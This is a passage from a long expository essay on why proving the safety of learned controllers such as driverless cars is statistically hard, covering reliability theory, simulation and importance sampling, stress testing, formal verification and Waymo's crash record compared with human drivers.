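Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes that billions of miles are needed. He points out that the RAND, Mobileye and Volvo estimates use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Using an exact method and a goal of eliminating road deaths, he finds that millions of miles are usually enough in the United States and China. Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles because its human drivers have so few fatal crashes.

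The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the required mileage depends more on the size of the improvement than on the choice of formula. If driverless cars were 90% safer than people, they would have a 92% chance of at most one death in 435 million miles, and that record would show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. Billions of miles are necessary only when the improvement is modest, but nobody knows how large the improvement is before the test.

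### The limits described in 1993

Two papers made the general argument long before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, a single failure would take about 114 years on average to appear, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

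The two NASA researchers then looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment on a small program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared mistakes made them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the engineers would believe the system was about 300 times safer than it was. Shared mistakes are common in practice.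 When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the target. The exception doesn't apply to a driving policy, which takes in new data many times a second.

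Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean record should persuade someone who starts with no opinion. For such a person, after t₀ hours without failure:

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the machine has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. It would need a billion observed hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

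Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. In records from a military-style command and control system, testing nearly 12 times as long raised the estimated average time between failures less than fourfold. The bugs that cause failures most often appear early, and those that remain rarely cause any. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

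A developer's good record adds only a little confidence. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and an observer had no other information, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%. A one-in-a-billion target requires near certainty. Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that it would still be much less than required.

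Both papers argue that nobody can know they have such reliable software before a very long period of use, though neither claims that it is impossible. Aviation dealt with this by leaving software out of the numerical target and certifying it on how carefully its makers developed it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not show that the product meets the target. British nuclear guidance never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate equipment.

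Later debate mostly refined the argument. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They add that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on how much reliability they could infer just from a system's makers having followed the practices for a given SIL. Meanwhile, targets had become stricter. Plans for a British reactor required a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed 20 years earlier.

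Some engineers conclude that software should have no numerical target, since people can easily deceive themselves with a number nobody can check. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. A calculation that ends in low confidence can still help someone decide whether to deploy the system.

Engineers have to rely more on testing for learned controllers than they did for software in 1993, because they can't gain confidence in a neural network by reading it before the first test, as they could with that software.

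### Starting from a prior belief

If testing alone can't show that a machine is safe enough, assessors need other evidence too, and Bayesian statistics can combine the two. An assessor states how likely each possible failure rate seems from the other evidence, then updates those beliefs with the test results. If the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate.

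Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only three inputs from the assessor: a goal ε for the failure rate, a confidence θ that the machine already meets it, and a floor below which no real machine's failure rate could fall. Many sets of beliefs fit these inputs, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim.

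To show that the true rate is below some limit p, the worst case is easy to describe when the test has no failures. If the machine meets its goal, it only just does so, with a rate of exactly ε. If it doesn't, its rate is just above p, where a clean test is least able to expose it. After n clean miles:

confidence = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal at a hundredth of that. The table shows the results of their formula for several starting beliefs, with a final confidence of 95%.

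| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior confidence cuts the required distance to a quarter of the RAND figure, and weak confidence nearly doubles it. In the last row, the conclusion comes entirely from the prior belief. Someone who is already 95% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a person needs no road test to conclude that it is at least as safe.

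The difficulty is therefore to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on an independent safeguard, such as a simple system that brings the car to a safe stop. If it contains no learned parts, engineers can check it by conventional means and look at how often similar systems have turned out to be sound. Even so, this evidence would have to be very strong to justify 90% confidence in a rate of at most one death per nine billion miles, and they say more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. Testing can't make up for setting the goal ε too loosely, because no number of failure-free miles will support a claim stricter than ε.

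The method is more practical for looser targets. For a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, an assessor who is already 90% sure that it fails no more than once in 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the distance needed to show that a car is as safe as human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The rise is so large because of the floor on the death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10^15 miles to allow for accidents such as a burst tyre. A car at this floor would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. After a death, the worst-case prior puts the whole 90% at the floor, so the death removes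 nearly all of that confidence.

This makes the result sensitive to the lowest death rate any car could achieve, which hardly mattered before. If the assessor could show that no car will ever do better than one death per trillion miles, 920 million miles would be enough. A company that calls its first fatal crash bad luck and asks to keep testing would therefore have good reason to study burst tyres and other unavoidable accidents, which could help establish that limit.

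The starting beliefs that give the lowest probability that the failure rate is below a limit can still underestimate the average rate, so an assessor has to work out the worst case separately for each question.

### Updates and new cities

All these calculations assume one version of the machine in one set of conditions, but developers often retrain learned controllers. If every monthly update reset the mileage count to zero, a company would need about 15,000 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph to collect 275 million miles before the next update.

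A strict reset can be justified even when most updates are improvements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that running the new version for a long time may be the only way to be confident in a fix. In some large programs, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in scenes unrelated to the fault the developers meant to correct.

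Steady improvement across past versions of a controller does not show that the newest version fails rarely enough. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) studied 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions on which control passed from the car to its test driver. Its best models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next disengagement. Such predictions help a company plan its tests, but a model fitted to past versions can't show that the latest update has raised the failure rate until the new version starts to fail.

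Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions even if the controller stays the same. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in a city where 1% of driving is in rain, then moves to one where 20% is. It has driven only 690,000 miles in rain, so by the rule of three its death rate in rain could be as high as 4.3 per million miles. In the second city, rain alone could then account for 87 deaths per 100 million miles, about 80 times the human rate. The car is probably much safer than that, but its record in the first city isn't enough to show it.

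Zhao and colleagues extend their method to both situations. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version, or the car in the new city, is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old one has just completed its 69 million clean miles.

| Confidence that the new one is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

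If the assessor has a 1% doubt about whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs more than a quarter of the original test miles. With a 20% doubt, it needs more miles than the old version did, even though the old record can only help. This happens because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its goal, but has said only that the new version is probably no worse. If the original reasons for confidence still apply, the assessor should say so, and the new version will need fewer miles.

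Engineers in other fields carry evidence over in this way. Makers of medical devices can argue that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, and European railways have a similar rule. The argument works best when the change is small and its effects are easy to trace. For systems with learned parts, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates in which the developer argues separately that a change is adequate, that the team has implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the tools for making changes are sound. The templates also list reasons why each claim might be false, for reviewers to check.

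Evidence from before an update applies most convincingly to the updated car when the car has an independent safeguard that the update doesn't change. If that safeguard prevents most of the harm, the car's overall failure rate may stay nearly constant while the learned policy changes. But the safeguard's past success was against the old policy's mistakes. A retrained policy may fail less often and still be more dangerous if more of its failures are ones the safeguard cannot stop.

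## Can simulation or proof measure failures too rare to observe?

A simulated crash hurts nobody, and developers can run thousands of simulated machines at once. But if a simulator presents situations as often as they occur in life, almost every run is uneventful, just as in road tests.

### The cost of random runs

The standard method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws random scenarios at their natural frequencies and counts the failures. If a failure has probability p and the tester makes n runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is:

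relative error ≈ 1/√(n × p)

Estimating p with an error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs, as Owen notes in *Monte Carlo* (2018). A one-in-a-million failure requires 100 million runs, about 100 of which end in failure, and a one-in-a-billion failure requires 100 billion.

Measuring the failure rate of even a much less reliable machine takes many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy that controls Go2, a four-legged robot, and fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 simulated runs. At that rate, fifty trials on the real robot would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

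Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 2,000 random simulations of a commercial truck's driving software in 26 hours. At that pace, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years. Spread over many machines at the paper's quoted price of $1.20 an hour each, the runs would cost about $1.6 million. A large company could pay that once but would have to pay again after every update, and a one-in-a-billion target would cost a thousand times more.

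### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the natural probability of a scenario x, and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws n scenarios from q, sets f(x) to 1 if the machine fails and to 0 if it doesn't, and calculates:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the scenario's weight. If the test makes a scenario 1,000 times more common than it is in real operation, a failure in that scenario counts for a thousandth as much.

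Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, that the simulated car crashes in 1% of those cut-ins, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true crash probability is then one in a million. The tester forces a cut-in in half the runs and leaves the other half to ordinary traffic:

1. Out of 20,000 runs, about 10,000 contain a cut-in.
2. The car crashes in about 100 of them.
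3. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
4. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The estimate still comes from about 100 crashes, so its error is still about 10%, but it takes 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

An ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities, and a single run would then give the exact failure rate. Building that distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, so testers have to guess where the failures are.

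A poor guess can make the estimate worthless. Most simulations involve many random choices, and a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them, so a few runs can get enormous weights. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project that averages 18 days will take more than 70. When he made every task four times longer on average, one run out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight, and the sample was about as informative as five ordinary runs. When he lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, the estimate's variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

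### Failures that the test never samples

Now suppose the car has a weakness that the tester doesn't know about. In one of every 10,000 runs, a child darts out from between parked cars, and the car hits the child in 3% of those cases. The true crash probability is now four in a million, but the test still forces only cut-ins. Its 10,000 ordinary runs will include about one such child and an average of 0.03 collisions.

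In 97% of such tests, the tester sees no collision with a child and reports one crash in a million, give or take 10%, when the true figure is four times that. In the other 3%, a collision with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The average over many repeated tests would be correct, but the tester runs only one.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that such an underestimate can go undetected, because the runs that would reveal it are missing from the results. According to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), the data look just as they would if the machine had fewer ways to fail. Automating the choice of sampling distribution doesn't rule out underestimates. In one of Owen's examples, a popular automatic method converges on one of two equally likely kinds of failure and gives about half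 the true probability.

Both papers recommend extra sampling around the most likely point in every failure region, which requires finding all the regions first. A common precaution is a "defensive mixture", which keeps a share of ordinary runs in the test, as the cut-in example did. With half the runs ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, so no single run can dominate as Owen's did. But the ordinary runs are also the only protection against unknown failures, and by the rule of three, 10,000 of them without a crash rule out only unknown failures more common than about 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling therefore saves almost no work on failures that testers don't know how to provoke, though it saves a great deal on the rest.

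### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the dangerous cases (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The simulated cars around the test car drive as recorded human drivers do, except that at certain moments one of them may make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The network sets the probability of that move and is trained to reduce the variance of the final estimate. To get around the curse of rarity, the team trained it only on moments when a crash was possible, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

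On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one test in 310 with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates settled after 156 and 117 tests, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each track. Each highway test covered only 400 metres, and on simulated trips of 25 kilometres the speed-up was smaller, at about 940 times.

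Feng and colleagues could check their answer against ordinary simulation because the car crashed often enough for 234 million runs to give a reliable rate. The comparison revealed that one version of their training method underestimated the crash rate. For a car that crashed a thousand times less often, the same comparison would take hundreds of billions of runs. The method also covers only the failures that its traffic can cause. The study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left weather and roadworks for later.

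### Stress testing a commercial truck

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without measuring how often they occur. It trains an adversary to disturb the machine, for instance by adding errors to its sensor readings. The adversary loses points at each step for using an unlikely disturbance. It also loses points if the run ends without a crash, and it loses more the further the machine stayed from crashing. The adversary therefore scores best when it finds the most probable disturbances that cause a crash.

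Researchers had tried the method mostly on simple academic driving models until Warner and colleagues applied it to software from Torc Robotics, a maker of driverless trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while the adversary shifts that vehicle's perceived position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly generates disturbances with a generative model and retrains the model on the most dangerous 30%.

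| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

The truck's real collision rate could be far from all three figures. As with the reactor controller, 2,000 runs without a collision rule out only rates above one in 670. The disturbances in the other two methods were chosen to cause collisions. The stress test also kept producing variations on one pattern, and the errors it used were far less likely than those from the diffusion model.

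The results are more useful for repairing the truck. Of the nine collisions that the diffusion model found, Warner and colleagues blame the planning software for five and classify the other four as beyond the truck's braking ability. They also condensed the stress-test collisions into three typical patterns of sensor error that a developer can work on, and these caused collisions again when replayed in the same and similar scenarios. But a search can only find failures that its disturbances can cause, and the only disturbance here was a sensor error in one vehicle's position. It would not have revealed that the Tempe software discarded a pedestrian's history whenever her label changed.

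*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines a search with an upper limit on the failure probability. According to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a statistical model first learns from early tests where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. Later tests concentrate on likely failures but include some ordinary cases, and the weighted results give a limit that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a cruise control and a drone, the limits were tighter than those from random testing. Both systems are far simpler than a car in a city, and DNV says the guarantee holds only if the simulator matches the real system.

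### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and extreme value theory offers a way to estimate crash rates by extrapolating from them. One measure of a near miss is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, which is negative in a crash.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with gaps under 1.5 seconds, 1,000 under 1 second and 100 under half a second. The count falls to a tenth each time the gap shrinks by half a second, so extending the trend to a gap of zero predicts about 10 crashes, even if nobody has yet seen one.

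The theory concerns the largest value in a big sample of independent measurements. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably scaled, settles down as the sample grows, it must approach one family of curves:

G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here z is the gap with its sign reversed, so the largest z is the closest call. The numbers μ and σ set the curve's position and width, and ξ sets the shape of its tail. The chance of at least one crash in a sample of that size is 1 − G(0). If ξ is near zero, the counts fall by a steady factor, as in the example. If ξ is positive, extreme cases are more common. If ξ is negative, the curve has a hard limit, which may be below zero, and then the calculated chance of a crash is zero. An analyst has to estimate ξ from a small number of close calls.

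He and colleagues list the method as a possible route to a safety guarantee, but caution that its assumptions may not hold in most practical cases. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. If hard braking prevents most of the remaining collisions at the last moment, the true number of collisions may be 1 instead of 10. If the car sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at all, it may hit people without a matching series of near misses, and the number may be 50.

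Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, study when this kind of extrapolation works. They start from a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues, which gives every test case a risk score and looks at the highest few, typically ten. If S(τ) is the share of cases that score above τ, the method fits a straight line to its logarithm and extends the line to a larger number of cases, n:

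log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

forecast of the score exceeded once in n cases = −(log n + b)/a

A tail is regular enough to forecast this way if its logarithm is close to a straight line and the test includes every kind of failure that matters in use. The forecast then tends to be somewhat too high, which is the safer error. If the test missed a rare kind of failure, the forecast can be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on two small systems, a language model that had to keep a password secret and a simulated agent that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grids were full of traps, so a test of around 100 grids usually contained no trap-filled grids, while 2,000 grids in deployment would contain about three.

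They then trained each model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. On the grids, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of 14, or 52 after a further statistical correction, and the agent's worst result also improved. These results are encouraging, but neither system is a physical machine, and the grid's risk scores came from an exact calculation that no one could do for a street. The training data also included the rare failures, so this method helps most with dangers the developer already knows about.

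### Proof, and the case of ACAS Xu

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. A program takes a network's exact weights and a range of inputs, and tries to prove that a property holds for every input in the range or to find an input that violates it.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers later trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right.

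Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked these networks in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. Each network contains 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two possible states. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex fixes a unit's state, splitting the problem in two, only when necessary, so it can rule out most combinations without examining them.

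One property concerned an aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved that "clear of conflict" was never the best-scoring advice in any of the 42 networks the team checked. The proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, which no number of tests could do. The program also found an input that broke a different property, and it ran out of time on a few checks.

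These proofs concern the network's advice at a single moment and assume the five numbers are correct, so they don't cover sensor errors or what happens once the aircraft starts to turn. In a 2022 paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the whole encounter. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters that ended in collision, which shows that a network can satisfy a list of sensible properties and still fail to prevent collisions.

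Larger policies are much harder to verify. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Newer programs are far faster than Reluplex, but robot policies can now have billions of weights, and He and colleagues note that current tools handle only some network designs. Simplifying the calculation saves time, but the program must then allow for the worst case in whatever was left out, so it may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

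Faster proof programs would not solve the problem of stating what to prove. "An aircraft straight ahead" can be defined by a range for each of five numbers. Nobody can write the equivalent definition for a car that drives by camera, because it would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian.

### Bounding the probability instead

He and colleagues conclude that engineers should stop trying to prove that a complex machine never fails. Their 2025 proposal, "provable probabilistic safety", is to prove that its failure probability is below a threshold θ. Engineers would use formal verification for the scenarios simple enough to allow it, and sampling for the rest. According to their first theorem, the machine meets the threshold if:

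simulated failure rate + sampling error + machine error + environment error < θ

Sampling error comes from the limited number of simulated runs. Machine error is the change in the failure rate caused by differences between the simulated machine and the real one, and environment error is the change caused by differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

The theorem is sound, and it allows for the occasional failures that every known controller has. Importance sampling can make the sampling error small. The machine and environment errors are the weak point, because they depend on how well the simulation matches reality. He et al. state in their second theorem that verifying the simple scenarios reduces the total error, but in the proof only the sampling error falls. The machine and environment errors do not change, because scenarios without failures never contributed to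 them.

Suppose the threshold is one failure in a million runs, the simulated rate is 0.2 in a million and the sampling error is 0.1 in a million. The two remaining errors can then total at most 0.7 in a million. A simulator could give 99.9% of situations the right probability and still exceed this limit, because the other 0.1% could all be failures, which would be 1,000 in a million.

Measuring the two errors from real outcomes would take more real runs than testing the machine directly. By the rule of three, it takes about 4.3 million real runs without a failure to show that the real machine has fewer than 0.7 extra failures per million, while testing the machine against the original threshold would take 3 million.

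The alternative is to measure the parts of the simulator separately, such as its sensor errors, braking and traffic behaviour, and then argue that small errors in the parts mean a small error in the failure rate. He and colleagues propose several research directions for this, including traffic models trained on recorded driving and extra corrections where the simulated and real frequencies differ most. Each software update would also require a new proof, and they know of no effective solution to this that anyone has put into practice. They rate their approach as reliable as a full proof and almost as feasible as simulation, but it can't be that reliable until someone shows how to bound the two errors at failure rates this low.

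### How far simulators differ from reality

A few groups have measured the mismatch by running the same controllers in both settings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Abhishek Kadian, Joanne Truong and colleagues built a virtual copy of a real laboratory and compared how well several navigation policies did in each. With the simulator's usual settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Some policies had learned to slide along the simulated walls, whereas a real robot that touches a wall tends to get stuck. Changing the settings raised the correlation to 0.84. But the team needed trials on a real robot to discover the problem, and so few trials would not have revealed a fault that affects one run in a million.

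Using part of the real machine in a simulation removes some of the simulation error. In the track tests by Feng and colleagues, the steering and brakes were real, so the simulation didn't need to model them. The other vehicles were virtual, so the tests provided little evidence about whether the car's sensors would have detected real ones, or whether real drivers behave like the simulated traffic.

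Warner and colleagues reduced their dependence on one part of the gap between simulation and reality, though they did not study the gap itself. They treated their model of sensor noise as a specification, an upper limit on how bad the sensors may be. If the real sensors stay within that limit, the truck should be at least as safe as it was in simulation. Someone still has to show that they do, including in the rare conditions where they work worst, which is another rare-event problem.

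Statistical methods can also correct a simulator's bias using a small number of matched real trials. Apurva Badithela, David Snyder and colleagues did this for robot arms in 2025 and needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. That reduction is modest compared with the thousandfold speed-ups within simulation, and it applies to average performance, where failures are common enough to observe.

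Real trials may be more informative when researchers use simulation to choose them. Daniel Fremont and colleagues (2020) simulated a driverless car meeting a pedestrian, then staged some of the safe and unsafe cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Most of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and nearly all the safe ones were safe. The few that were safe only in simulation matter most, because a developer who trusted the simulator would never have staged them.

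## What does the record of deployed machines show?

Some learned controllers have been in service long enough to have a safety record. The largest record with published crash rates comes from Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. These were the latest data Waymo had released as of late November 2026.

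| Crashes in which | Waymo | Expected of human drivers over the same distance | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| anyone reported an injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo publishes the rates and the differences, and the numbers of crashes follow from them. They include crashes that other drivers caused.

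### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total driving in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each small area by how much its cars drive there. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

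Waymo counts crashed vehicles when it compares its cars with human drivers, because counting crashes would make its cars look worse than they are. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash in 200 miles.

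About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, where a correction would probably increase its advantage over human drivers.

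Crash rates rise late at night, but the comparison can't adjust for time of day because its estimates of human driving are annual averages. Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, therefore compared them with recent models only. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those models, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages.

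The reduction varies by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but it does less to prevent the vehicle behind from hitting the car.

All these rates average over every software version since the service began. Waymo does not split them by version because smaller samples would make the results less certain, so the record has no separate rate for the version now on the road.

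### A rate that rests on three crashes

The rate of 0.01 per million miles is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. An exact 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.032. Even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human benchmark, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

An earlier release from Waymo, covering about 170 million miles, also implied three serious crashes. The cars therefore drove about 100 million more miles without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had around 20 over that distance. One weakness is that Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

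The evidence from single cities is much weaker. According to Waymo (2026), human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars had driven in Atlanta by then, and its cars had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

The number of serious crashes may also have risen since June. *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026) reports that a driver was critically injured in a collision with a Waymo car in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026. Police were still investigating the cause the next day. A fourth serious crash would raise the rate by a third, ignoring the miles driven since June.

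### The Insurance Institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They started from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA when an automated car crashes. For July 2021 to December 2024, these included 1,692 records of 977 incidents. About a quarter of the incidents were irrelevant, for example because they happened off public roads or with a person driving.

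The remaining 736 included many trivial contacts that human drivers would never report. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to the car's expensive sensors, since ordinary cars don't have them. Only 159 crashes met this standard, including the ones they marked "maybe", and 64 of them involved a Waymo car with no driver.

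Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | All crashes a person would report, IIHS | Injury crashes, IIHS | Injury crashes, Waymo through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |
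| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 77% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | none occurred | 84% lower |
| All areas | 68% lower | 81% lower | 82% lower |

The institute's 68% is smaller than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes that damaged only property. On injury crashes alone, the two results nearly match, although the methods differ. Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. The institute left out minor complaints of pain and made no such adjustment. Its injury rates for Waymo's cars and for human drivers are therefore both about 40% of the rates Waymo reports, and the ratio between them is almost the same.

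In San Francisco, the human benchmark for Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on which drivers are included. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, who had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and is about 4.6 per million miles even without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

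Austin's result comes from two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The IIHS press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the difference as 4%. Waymo has since driven almost 40 times as far in Austin, and its injury rate there is well below the benchmark.

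The study's limitations could bias its result for or against Waymo. Seven of the 64 crashes had an unknown level of injury. Counting all such crashes as injury crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers, would lower the reduction from 81% to 75%. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so night driving may have made Waymo's results worse.

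Waymo's car was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect for driverless cars from all companies, using crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That part of the gap still benefits the public, but it doesn't come from better driving. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's airbag result, since the company says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

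The institute is independent of Waymo, but its study used mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies. The study is therefore a good check on Waymo's method but only a partial check on its raw figures.

### What is wrong with the federal data

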